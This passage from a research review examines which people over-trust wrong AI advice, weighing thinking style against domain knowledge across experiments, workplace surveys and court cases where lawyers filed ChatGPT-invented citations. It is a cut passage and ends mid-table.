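Two statistical problems make it hard to compare the predictors fairly. Range restriction occurs when the people in a study differ less on a trait than people in general do, as radiologists do in their knowledge of X-rays. For a correlation r in the general population, the correlation in a narrower group is roughly

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where u is the trait's standard deviation in the narrower group divided by its standard deviation in the population. Suppose that the correlation between knowledge of physics and following wrong advice is −0.40 in the population, and that knowledge varies half as much among psychology students. The correlation among the students will then be about −0.21.

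Only 3 per cent of the expertise ratings in Jones and colleagues' experiments were "advanced", so we can learn little from them about real experts. Students probably also vary less than the public in need for cognition, because people who dislike thinking are less likely to go to university. But the reduction in range is likely to be greater for physics knowledge, since almost none of these students had chosen to specialise in physics.

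Unreliable measures weaken the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation. A measure's reliability, from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a measure of knowledge has a reliability of 0.36 and the other measure is perfectly reliable, a true correlation of −0.40 will appear as −0.40 × √0.36 = −0.24. A study needs about 47 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.40, but about 135 for one of −0.24.

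The measure of who gives in is also unreliable, because each participant in these experiments had only three conversations in which the advisor disagreed with them. This weakens the correlations with both thinking style and knowledge, whereas a poor measure of knowledge weakens only the correlation with knowledge.

A poor measure of knowledge can create an apparent effect of thinking style. Suppose that knowledge has a correlation of −0.40 with over-trust and 0.40 with need for cognition, and that need for cognition has no effect of its own. If a researcher measures need for cognition perfectly, measures knowledge with a reliability of 0.36 and puts both in one regression, the standardised coefficients will be about −0.21 for knowledge and −0.11 for need for cognition. The measure captures too little of knowledge for the regression to adjust for it fully, so some of the effect of knowledge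 shows up in the coefficient for need for cognition. The 3.9 points that Jones and colleagues report may partly reflect this, since the adjustments they list for that analysis don't include expertise.

Xu and colleagues found that, among doctors and medical students, greater knowledge of skin disease and higher scores on the reflection questions were each associated with less deference to the AI after adjusting for the other.

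### Students who know more programming

Pitts and colleagues also measured both need for cognition and programming knowledge, in 50 students who solved 14 Python problems with a chatbot's suggestions, six of which were flawed. Neither measure was significantly correlated with the share of flawed suggestions that students followed, so the results don't really support the paper's description of programming knowledge as protection against accepting flawed advice.

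Students who knew more about programming, or who enjoyed thinking about code, tended to reject fewer good suggestions (the correlations were −0.44 for programming knowledge and −0.31 for need for cognition). The two traits also had almost identical correlations (0.370 and 0.371) with "appropriate reliance", the share of all 14 suggestions that a student handled correctly. Because eight of the 14 suggestions were good, a student could raise this score just by accepting more of those, without being any better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

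These students behaved differently from the tutors and dermatology professionals, who tended to reject good advice along with bad. Perhaps this is because someone who can read code can see that a suggestion will work, while a tutor judging whether praise is effective, or a dermatologist judging a photograph, can't check the advice that way. A student who can't follow the code may reject a good suggestion because it looks strange, or try to use it and make a mistake.

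The lack of a significant link between either trait and overreliance isn't strong evidence that neither matters. With 50 people, a real correlation of −0.24 would reach significance only about 39 per cent of the time. All the students were taking computing courses and already knew some Python, which restricts the range of knowledge. Six flawed suggestions also give only a rough score for each student. The study can't separate the two traits, because Pitts and colleagues report only simple correlations and their need-for-cognition items are about programming.

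### Headlines, hallucinations and drafts

Self-rated knowledge did worse still in an experiment on news. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated how true 20 headlines or trivia statements were, saw an AI's verdict and rated them again. The AI was GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, and about half its verdicts were wrong. Some participants also saw the AI's explanation. In one, the AI invented a bus tour to support a false headline about Planned Parenthood.

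Scores on three cognitive reflection problems were not reliably related to how much the wrong verdicts affected people's belief in headlines, with or without an explanation. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest that such people may be overconfident. However, the analysis treats all the ratings as independent even though each person gave 20, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. People also rated their knowledge after judging the headline, so if they had already read the explanation, a convincing one may have made them feel well informed.

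Danry and colleagues tested reflection and knowledge in separate models, so their results can't show whether either matters after accounting for the other. The results do give another reason to distrust self-ratings of knowledge, because a person who has read a lot of bad information about a topic will sincerely report knowing a lot about it.

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) varied how much knowledge people needed, but didn't measure how much they had. The 560 participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers that were true, slightly wrong or badly wrong. People with a high need for cognition gave lower ratings to the badly wrong answers (p = 0.016), but not to the slightly wrong ones (p = 0.80) or the true ones (p = 0.91). General suspicion would have lowered their ratings of true answers too, so this is some evidence that reflective people judge answers better.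 The overall persuasion rates in Jones and colleagues' experiments couldn't provide such evidence.

It also fits the idea that reflection helps only people who know enough to see that something is wrong. Most adults know enough to doubt a badly wrong answer if they stop to think, but a subtle error may require knowledge they don't have. Nahar and colleagues similarly conclude that people need both the motivation and the ability to detect false information. They also found that people with a high need for cognition were more confident in all their ratings, including those of the subtle errors, on which they did no better than anyone else.

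Other measures of thinking style don't necessarily give the same result. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. In its AI-assisted writing tasks, people with higher scores were less accurate at judging the AI's output (odds ratio 0.72, p < 0.001). Perhaps people who are ready to revise their opinions also do so when the AI is wrong. A reflective style can mean resisting an argument or considering it fairly, and these have opposite effects when the argument is bad.

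### Knowing about AI

The evidence so far suggests that knowing a lot about chatbots doesn't protect people who know little about a subject from over-trusting AI answers. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news article from October 2025, describes two experiments by Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and their colleagues. About 500 people solved logical reasoning problems from the admission test for American law schools, with half of the participants using ChatGPT. They then estimated how well they had done, with a bonus for accurate estimates.

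Participants did better with ChatGPT but overestimated the improvement. The people who perform worst usually overestimate themselves most, but this pattern disappeared among ChatGPT users, and those with higher AI literacy were more overconfident. Most participants asked ChatGPT only once per problem, often by pasting in the question, and accepted the answer.

The result suggests that people who know about AI are no better at noticing when it has given them a wrong answer. Someone who knows how often chatbots fail still has to find the flaw in a particular answer, which here takes skill at logic. But overestimating a score is different from accepting a wrong answer, because a person could follow ChatGPT exactly as often as its accuracy warrants and still think they had got more right than they had.

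AI literacy was unrelated to whether the programming students followed flawed suggestions, rejected good ones or handled suggestions correctly overall. Pitts and colleagues suspect that their questionnaire measured familiarity with AI rather than the ability to assess its output. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students rated their own AI skills and how well they monitor their own thinking. Neither rating predicted how they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task or how well they did. Both studies relied on self-ratings, so a practical test of whether people can spot a chatbot's typical failures might still predict who over-trusts it.

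## Experiments that change effort, knowledge or difficulty

Researchers can also change how hard people think, or what they know, and see whether they accept fewer wrong answers. Suppose a coin toss decides which students have to wait 30 seconds before they see a chatbot's answer about the pond. On average, the two groups will have the same physics knowledge, intelligence and trust in AI. If those who waited make fewer mistakes, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the wait must be the reason. The researchers don't need a good measure of physics knowledge, because they don't have to adjust for it.

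An experiment that changes effort, knowledge or difficulty shows what can change people's behaviour, but not necessarily why they differ in the first place. Suppose that checking an answer lowers the chance of accepting a wrong one from 80 to 40 per cent, and that Ana normally checks 30 per cent of answers and Ben 35 per cent. Making them check every answer would help both a lot, but the difference in how often they normally check would explain a gap of only two percentage points in how often they accept wrong answers (0.05 × 40).

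Waiting 30 seconds doesn't make Ana a reflective person either. Someone who has enjoyed hard thinking for twenty years has had a lot of practice at it and has probably learned more, and experimenters can't randomly assign those years of practice and learning.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI gave correct advice on three-quarters of the questions. When it was wrong, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the second most.

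Each participant tried two randomly chosen designs. The possibilities included having no AI, seeing the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and using one of three designs meant to make participants think. In those three, participants answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

The table shows which ingredient people removed when the AI was wrong. Need for cognition is split at the median. The figures are adjusted averages, so the rows don't add up to exactly 100.

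| Participants | Design | Right ingredient | AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Everyone | Made to think | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| High need for cognition | Advice shown immediately | 8% | 77% | 16% |
| High need for cognition | Made to think | 29% | 57% | 15% |
| Low need for cognition | Advice shown immediately | 9% | 50% | 38% |
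| Low need for cognition | Made to think | 26% | 37% | 39% |

The thinking designs cut overreliance from 64 to 48 per cent (p = 0.003). Some of the drop may be because people who never clicked the button had no advice to follow, although the three designs did not differ reliably.

Accuracy over all the questions hardly changed (56 per cent with immediate advice and 57 per cent with the thinking designs), so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, which implies that accuracy when it was right was about 72 per cent with immediate advice and 67 per cent with the thinking designs. If we treat these as the rates at which people followed right advice, d′ is roughly 0.22 with immediate advice and 0.49 with the thinking designs, while c rises from −0.47 to −0.20. So people became warier, but also somewhat better at telling right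 advice from wrong.

People high in need for cognition followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often than people low in it, with either kind of design. This seems to contradict the style account, but the last column of the table explains much of it. When the AI was wrong, the two groups found the right ingredient about equally often, because people low in need for cognition often avoided the AI's mistake by making a different one. When the AI was right, people high in need for cognition did far better. With immediate advice, they found the right ingredient about 85 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for people low in the trait, who may have paid less attention to the AI or to the task.

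Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the thinking designs helped people high in need for cognition more. The share of fully correct answers (right ingredient removed and best replacement chosen) rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in the trait (p = 0.002). It rose from 3 to 6 per cent among the rest, which was not a reliable change. By the same rough calculation, d′ also rose more in the first group (from about 0.31 to 0.70) than in the second (from about 0.18 to 0.33). But Buçinca and colleagues report no test of the difference between the groups, and people low in need for cognition improved almost as much at finding the right ingredient (by 17 percentage points, against 21 for people high in it).

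If the pattern is real, it is hard to explain with a simple version of the style account. On that account, people who enjoy thinking should already be checking the AI's suggestions, so a design that makes everyone think should help other people most. Perhaps even people who enjoy thinking don't bother to when an answer is already on the screen. Or perhaps they made better use of the extra thinking because they knew more about food or reasoned better, neither of which the experiment measured.

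The thinking designs also lowered trust in the AI among people high in need for cognition, from 3.89 to 3.56 on a five-point scale (p = 0.02), but not among other participants. This shows that low trust can result from examining the AI's advice more closely, which matters for interpreting the strong link between trust and surrender in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

### Showing people how much they ask for

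Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to change people's habits between problems. They had 704 adults practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with a chatbot that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only on request. After each problem, some participants read a short note on how they had just used the chatbot, what this meant for their practice and what to notice about their own understanding. Maier and colleagues call this metacognitive feedback, meaning feedback that helps people monitor their own thinking. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had requested, down from ten points to one if they had asked for the whole solution. Another group got both the notes and the points scheme.

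The notes roughly halved the odds that people asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, p = 0.026) and improved their scores on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51, p = 0.030). The evidence for both effects is rather weak, because the tests were one-sided, counting only changes in the predicted direction, and the confidence intervals extend to about no effect. In raw terms, people asked for the answer on 18 per cent of problems with the ordinary chatbot and 13 per cent with the notes. The points scheme had no reliable effect on either outcome.

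People with a high need for cognition asked for fewer answers, and each extra point on the scale roughly halved the odds (odds ratio 0.52). People who felt confident they could do fractions without AI also asked for fewer (0.32). But neither trait reliably changed how much the notes helped. If people who dislike thinking ask for answers because they don't consider whether they should, a note that makes them consider it should help them most. However, only about 40 per cent of the people with the ordinary chatbot ever asked for a complete answer, so the experiment may have been too small to detect such a difference.

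Confidence about fractions partly reflects knowledge, since people who are good at fractions have reason to feel confident. Maier and colleagues analyzed each trait separately, and people with a high need for cognition also did better on the test without AI. So some of them may have asked for fewer answers because they could already solve the problems.

This experiment concerns over-trust only indirectly. Maier and colleagues had tuned the chatbot until every number it gave in their checks was correct, so someone who copied its answer was not following wrong advice. The result shows who is willing to do the work themselves, which, according to the style account, is the first step towards catching a mistake, but the experiment didn't test whether those people would have caught one.

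### Paying people and telling them when they are wrong

In their third study, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people the same kind of reasoning puzzles as before, with a chatbot that was again wrong about half the time. About half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. The others got no bonus or feedback. As in Study 2, everyone did one randomly placed problem without the chatbot.

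| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejects wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot is right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot is wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The first two rows cover only problems on which people opened the chat. They give these values for discrimination and the criterion:

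No bonus or feedback: d′ = z(0.876) − z(0.800) ≈ 0.31, c ≈ −1.00

Bonus and feedback: d′ = z(0.922) − z(0.577) ≈ 1.22, c ≈ −0.81

People with the bonus and feedback rejected more than twice as much wrong advice, without rejecting more right advice. Their d′ was much higher and their c only slightly higher, as we would expect if they had become better at telling right advice from wrong and not merely more suspicious. They still followed 57.7 per cent of the wrong answers.

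However, they had also become much better at the puzzles. Someone who ignored the chatbot and gave the tempting answer whenever they were wrong would have a d′ of about −0.38 if they were right 42.4 per cent of the time, and about 0.73 if they were right 64.2 per cent of the time. Better puzzle-solving could therefore account for all of the observed rise of 0.9, because it could raise d′ by 1.1 without any change in how people treated advice.

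The accuracy figures also suggest this. Wrong advice from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in the group without the bonus and feedback (from 42.4 to 30.7) and by 18.7 points in the group with them (from 64.2 to 45.5). The bonus and feedback helped people give more right answers on their own, but wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by about the same proportion in both groups (28 and 29 per cent).

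It is also hard to tell what made people better at the puzzles. The money may have led them to try harder, which would support an explanation based on effort. But the feedback also taught them much of the knowledge that helps with puzzles of this kind. A person who answers "ten cents" to a problem like the bat-and-ball one and learns that this is wrong knows to look for a trap in the next problem.

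Feedback also shows people that the chatbot makes mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback made people much less willing to believe a chatbot that was always wrong. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study was wrong at random, so knowing that it made mistakes would be a reason to reject more of its advice, whether right or wrong. But people with the bonus and feedback followed more of its right answers, so they had probably learned more about the puzzles or thought harder about them, and not just become warier of the chatbot.

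Testing the bonus and the feedback in separate groups would have helped to separate the effects of the two. The points scheme failed in the fractions experiment, which is a hint that rewards alone may do little, but those points had no cash value and people earned them by asking for less help, not by catching mistakes.

### Giving people domain knowledge

Researchers can give randomly chosen people information that an experienced investor would use, though not the experience itself. Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, did this in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend money to strangers through a website. The participants, who were not experts, all invested with the help of an AI assistant. Some also had access to domain knowledge that expert decision makers had identified as useful.

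When the assistant was wrong, participants with this knowledge relied on it less and reported trusting it less. This is the most direct experimental support for the knowledge account, because the two groups differed only in what the researchers had given them. However, the participants with this knowledge did no better overall on their investments. They may also have rejected some good advice, like the tutors and dermatology professionals, which would be consistent with their lower trust.

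*A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis by Dikmen, describes an investing experiment with 60 participants. One group had the domain knowledge on a separate display, another had it built into the AI assistant, and a third had none. Participants with the knowledge again relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but here they also performed better at the task. The knowledge had only a limited effect on what they thought of the AI. Domain knowledge therefore reduced overreliance in both accounts, but they differ on whether it improved people's decisions.

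Unlike knowledge people already have, information on a screen has to be read and applied, so it helps only those who make the effort. In the lending experiments, it may also have prompted people to think about loans they would otherwise have left to the AI, in which case part of its effect came from added effort. This would be the reverse of Shaw and Nave's case, where they set out to make people try harder but also taught them something.

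A display like this separates knowledge from everything that usually comes with it. A professional lender might resist bad advice because of age, confidence, a sense of responsibility or a reflective temperament. The participants who had the display differed from the others in these ways only by chance or as a result of reading it.

### Making the decision harder

Varying the difficulty of the questions has a similar advantage. If the same people follow more bad advice on hard questions than on easy ones, their lasting traits can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in their experiment with biographies. They also randomly assigned 97 of the 200 participants to see the highlighted words.

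They scored the difficulty of each biography as

d = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

where a is the share of unaided people who chose the most popular of the five professions. If 92 per cent of people chose the same one, d is 0.1. If 60 per cent did, it is 0.5, and if people split evenly among all five, it is 1. The 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong ranged from 0.1 to 0.66. The score measures disagreement, not error, so a biography that misled nearly everyone in the same way would count as easy.

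The highlights reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on easy biographies but, if anything, increased it on the hardest, and this change with difficulty was significant (p = 0.039). Highlights save people some of the effort of checking, so if people accepted wrong suggestions only because checking was too much trouble, highlights should have helped on hard biographies too. They seem to have helped only people who could already tell, for example, a surgeon from a physician.

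Two other results weaken this evidence. The corresponding result for accuracy was not significant (p = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and compared people who had the highlights with people who had no AI at each level. They found no reliable difference at any level, including the easy one (p = 0.14).

The researchers also asked people afterwards how much they had thought about the AI's wrong suggestions, and 91 answered. Their answers did not vary reliably with difficulty (p = 0.37). If these recollections are accurate, less thought does not explain why people followed more bad advice on hard biographies. But people are not very good at remembering how much they thought about something, and those who answered may have been more diligent than those who didn't.

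A question can also be hard because it takes a lot of work. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues contrast with their own, anyone who made enough effort could find the single correct route. Explanations did reduce overreliance on the harder mazes, provided they made the AI's answer easy to check. This fits an account based on effort, because people who know what a correct route looks like may still not want to trace it. But following the AI's reasoning about an ambiguous biography doesn't tell people which profession is right.

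*The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (Li, Chen and Demartini, 2026) appears to be a further test, since it compares general topics with ones that require expertise. The researchers asked 30 students, half of them from chemical or environmental engineering, for their opinions on eight topics. Four involved chemistry, such as long-lasting industrial pollutants, and four were general, such as whether to ban TikTok. The students then read five short texts on each topic, some written by AI and some by people, and could change their minds.

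Li and colleagues report that students were less likely to change their opinions on the chemistry topics, but the type of topic does not appear among the significant predictors in their statistical model. Students' self-reported familiarity with a topic does. Each step up on a five-point familiarity scale multiplied the odds of changing their opinion by about 0.61 (p = 0.013).

This study can't show who over-trusts AI, because the researchers had checked all the texts for accuracy. Students who changed their minds may have been learning something, and stubbornness may explain why others didn't. Many of the questions, like the one about TikTok, also have no right answer.

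The interviews afterwards are more informative. Students without a chemistry background said the chemistry topics were hard to follow, and they tended to rely on the texts' conclusions and keep their first opinion. PhD students in the field judged the texts by their own reading of the chemistry. But even students with the relevant background, whose knowledge helped them assess the content, failed to notice that the researchers had swapped the labels on half the topics, presenting AI texts as human and human texts as AI.

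### Effort without knowledge, and knowledge without effort

The meal experiment gives the best evidence that people can have knowledge and not use it. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who saw the wrong suggestion immediately. Buçinca and colleagues assigned the designs at random, so both groups must have had similar knowledge of food. Making people think brought back 19 of the 41 lost percentage points.

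Professionals may also leave some of their knowledge unused. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an Arizona State University news article, describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate decisions when Tian Lu, a researcher at the university, encouraged them to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. They presumably learned nothing new about lending from the encouragement, so they must have had knowledge they were not applying.

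Effort without knowledge seems to help much less, although the evidence for this is weaker. It rests mainly on the hard biographies, where help with checking the AI did not reduce overreliance, and on the weak results for thinking style in tasks such as approving loans or answering questions about Lojban. None of these experiments varied effort and knowledge together, so we can't be certain that effort helps people more when they know the subject, as it should if catching a mistake requires both.

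Many experiments require participants to choose an answer, so people who think hard about an unfamiliar subject and realize they don't know the answer can't say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer. Those who could consult an AI were less willing to say they didn't know than those who couldn't, even when its advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. If Ana had asked no one about the pond, she might have admitted that she had no idea. The chatbot gave her an answer to repeat, and thinking harder might have helped her most by reminding her that she couldn't check it.

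## Surveys of users and mistakes made by professionals

In almost all experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and knew which AI answers were wrong. At work, people decide for themselves what to ask and whether to check the answer, and they may never learn that it was wrong. Evidence of over-trust at work therefore comes mostly from people's own accounts and from mistakes that someone else happened to notice.

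### Workers who report thinking critically

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. Participants described three tasks they had done with AI and said whether they had thought critically during each. For each task, they also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output. They then filled in questionnaires on how much they reflect on their work, a measure of thinking style, and how much they trust AI in general.

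Participants reported critical thinking in 59 per cent of the 936 usable examples. The table shows how the odds of reporting it varied with each rating, after adjusting for the other ratings.

| Difference between workers or tasks | Odds multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|
| One point more confident in the AI | 0.50 | < 0.001 |
| One point more confident of doing the task without AI | 1.30 | 0.026 |
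| One point more confident of evaluating the output | 1.36 | 0.046 |
| One standard deviation more reflective | 1.68 | < 0.001 |
| One standard deviation more trusting of AI in general | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These results give some support to both explanations of over-trust. More reflective workers reported more critical thinking, and so did workers who felt able to do the task themselves. Two extra points of self-confidence were associated with about the same increase in reported critical thinking as one extra standard deviation of reflectiveness, so neither is clearly more important.

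Confidence in the AI at a particular task mattered a lot, but general trust in AI made no difference once the analysis included the other ratings. Someone might let ChatGPT correct their grammar but not their accounts, for example. Each person described three tasks, so some of these associations may come from people taking more care over some tasks than others, which a lasting thinking style can't explain. The analysis doesn't separate these differences within people from differences between them.

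However, the survey didn't measure over-trust. Lee and colleagues had no record of whether the AI's answers were right, and someone who checks less because the AI is good at a task isn't necessarily making a mistake. They also warn that self-confidence may not match real expertise.

Users' reports of thinking critically are weak evidence that they checked anything. The survey's examples of critical thinking included checking the tone of an email, and participants understood the term just as broadly. Comparing the AI's output with outside sources was mentioned by 114 people, but 45 mentioned adjusting its style and 30 mentioned writing better prompts. So a nurse who compared a leaflet with her hospital's diabetes guidelines and a scientist who removed boastful language from an abstract could both report thinking critically. Participants also sometimes confused putting less effort into the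 task with putting less into thinking critically.

The evidence for the link with reflectiveness has another weakness, because both measures depend on how people see themselves. Someone who likes to think of themselves as reflective will tend to say so on the questionnaire and to remember thinking critically at work. Participants also filled in the questionnaire just after describing how critically they had thought about three tasks, which may have influenced their answers.

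People who did check an AI answer may still have missed the mistake. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to false AI output, distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it, verifying it successfully, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly. In one experiment on choosing cars, people were more satisfied with an AI search tool than with ordinary search, even when the AI tool led them to worse decisions.

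Lee and colleagues also asked why people had not thought critically. In their answers, 83 people mentioned trust in the AI or reliance on it, 55 mentioned the triviality of the task, and 44 mentioned lack of time. Another 58 described obstacles to judging the AI's output, such as not knowing the subject. This last number may well be too low, because people who lack the knowledge to spot a mistake often won't realise that they lack it.

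### A partner, ChatGPT and five false citations

Court records provide better evidence of what professionals do, because opposing lawyers and judges have reason to check what a lawyer files. These records include many filings that cite cases invented by AI. Such errors are unusually easy to attribute to AI, because a lawyer working without it may misread a case but will hardly ever make one up.

One well-documented example comes from Alabama, where a prisoner, Frankie Johnson, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. Dunn's lawyers, from the firm Butler Snow, wanted to question Johnson under oath before any trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) and the explanation that Butler Snow (2025) gave the court describe what happened:

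1. A lawyer at the firm drafted a request for permission to question Johnson and sent it to the partner who supervised him.
2. The partner wanted case law for a point he already took to be well established, that the questioning could go ahead while the two sides were still arguing about other evidence. He asked ChatGPT and added four citations to the draft without looking them up.
3. The first lawyer corrected the grammar and typing errors and filed the request on 7 May 2025. He didn't usually check citations that his supervisors added, and he didn't know that these came from ChatGPT.
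4. The partner added a fifth citation from ChatGPT to another document, which he sent back at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. The head of the practice group skimmed the document that evening and approved it within about fifteen minutes. The first lawyer filed it the next day.
5. On 15 May, Johnson's lawyers told the court that the citations appeared to be fabricated. The judge searched for the cases too, without success. The only case that anyone could find under one of the names was from 1939 and concerned a traffic offence.

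The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The partner's firm had warned its lawyers in June 2023 that a chatbot's output can look well researched but be entirely wrong, and he admitted that he knew about the firm's limits on using AI.

His two colleagues did not know that ChatGPT was involved, so they over-trusted the partner rather than the AI. The head of the group told the court that in more than ten years he had never known the partner to add any other citation without validating it. The judge pointed out that the group head had described no way of knowing this, since he normally assumed that other people had checked.

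Another law firm later examined more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented cases. This is weak evidence that the partner is usually careful with AI output, because he told the court that he had never used a public chatbot to find citations for any other filing. As far as anyone knows, he failed to check ChatGPT's citations every time he used them in court.

### Knowing the law and knowing whether a case exists

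The partner knew the relevant law, and the firm's corrected filings cited real cases that supported the same points. At first sight, his mistake seems a clear example of an expert over-trusting AI in his own field.

But a lawyer can know the law without knowing whether a particular case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) mentions a free database, CourtListener, with more than 18 million citations, and no lawyer could remember more than a tiny fraction of them. Knowing the law may even make an invented case harder to spot. ChatGPT had cited its cases for points that the partner knew to be right, so he saw no conflict that would have prompted him to check them. The judge refused to treat the lawyers more leniently for having been right about the law, partly because doing so would encourage unverified AI use by lawyers who already felt sure of their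 conclusions.

Legal expertise should still have helped him in another way, since any lawyer knows how to look up a case and that courts expect it. He didn't use this knowledge. The people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment who followed bad advice about meals probably also had knowledge they didn't use, but he had far more to lose.

Invented cases are only one kind of legal mistake that AI makes. Hicks lists four, with what it takes to catch each.

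| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Looking up the citation |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| A real case that a later court has overturned | A citator, which tracks whether a decision is still good law |
| An argument that hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Anyone willing to spend a minute checking can catch a citation to a nonexistent case, even without knowing any law, but catching a weak argument takes legal knowledge as well as care. The AI mistakes in court records are mostly nonexistent cases, perhaps because a judge can easily confirm that a case doesn't exist, while a weak argument looks like ordinary legal work. Court records therefore probably overstate how much lack of effort explains the full range of mistakes that lawyers accept from AI.

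Hicks cites recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments when writing legal briefs. If AI invents fewer cases but still makes these subtler mistakes, domain knowledge will matter more for catching them.

### What the court records leave out

The best-known record of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. In late November 2026, it contained 2,334 cases from around the world (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

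Those 800 cases show that people with legal training still make these mistakes, but not whether the training makes mistakes less likely. To find out, we would need to know how often each group uses AI. Suppose that self-represented people account for 1,500 cases and lawyers for 800. If self-represented people had filed 100,000 documents written with AI and lawyers 400,000, the error rates would be 1.5 and 0.2 per cent. If the document counts were swapped, lawyers would have the higher rate, at about 0.8 per cent compared with 0.4.

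The same problem affects comparisons among lawyers. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 American cases from the database involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the firms responsible, 90 per cent had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. Pfefferkorn suggests that such lawyers are short of time and support, which may be true. But she also says that small practices dominate the profession, so they would make up much of the list even if firm size made no difference.

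The database also leaves out mistakes that lawyers caught before filing and mistakes that nobody noticed. Charlotin mainly includes cases in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material. In a California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. According to a law blog post by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), the opposing lawyers apparently didn't realise this until the court raised it. If the court had missed it too, the case would not be in the database.

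The lawyer who filed that brief had used ChatGPT to improve his writing. According to the Daily Journal, he said he hadn't known that chatbots invent things and had looked only at the format of the result. Pfefferkorn found many other lawyers who hadn't understood that AI could be wrong. The Alabama partner did understand this, so ignorance can't explain every case. None of these records includes a measure of thinking style, and we can't infer one from the mistake without assuming what we want to find out.

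Even the trend over time is hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before, but missing fewer invented cases because the tools produce fewer.

Part of the fall may also come from a delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if the quarterly figures go by decision date. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated the total at 712 in late December 2025. Charlotin would then have added more than 200 older cases since, and the counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

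### Watching people use a chatbot

Logs avoid some of these problems, because they record what people did whether or not anyone noticed a mistake. But a log of ordinary work seldom includes the right answers. One analysis of programmers using AI suggestions found that the share they accepted predicted well how productive they felt. Without knowing which suggestions were wrong, we can't tell whether the programmers who accepted the largest share were over-trusting the AI or had learned that it was usually right.

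Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, solved this by planting the errors. They had 77 people do three realistic tasks with a chatbot while a browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. In one task, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, and the chatbot defended a wrong ranking. In the other two, they summarised an article, with 11 planted errors, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 20.

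The researchers cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups that were associated with high or low overreliance.

| Task | Typical of high overreliance | Typical of low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
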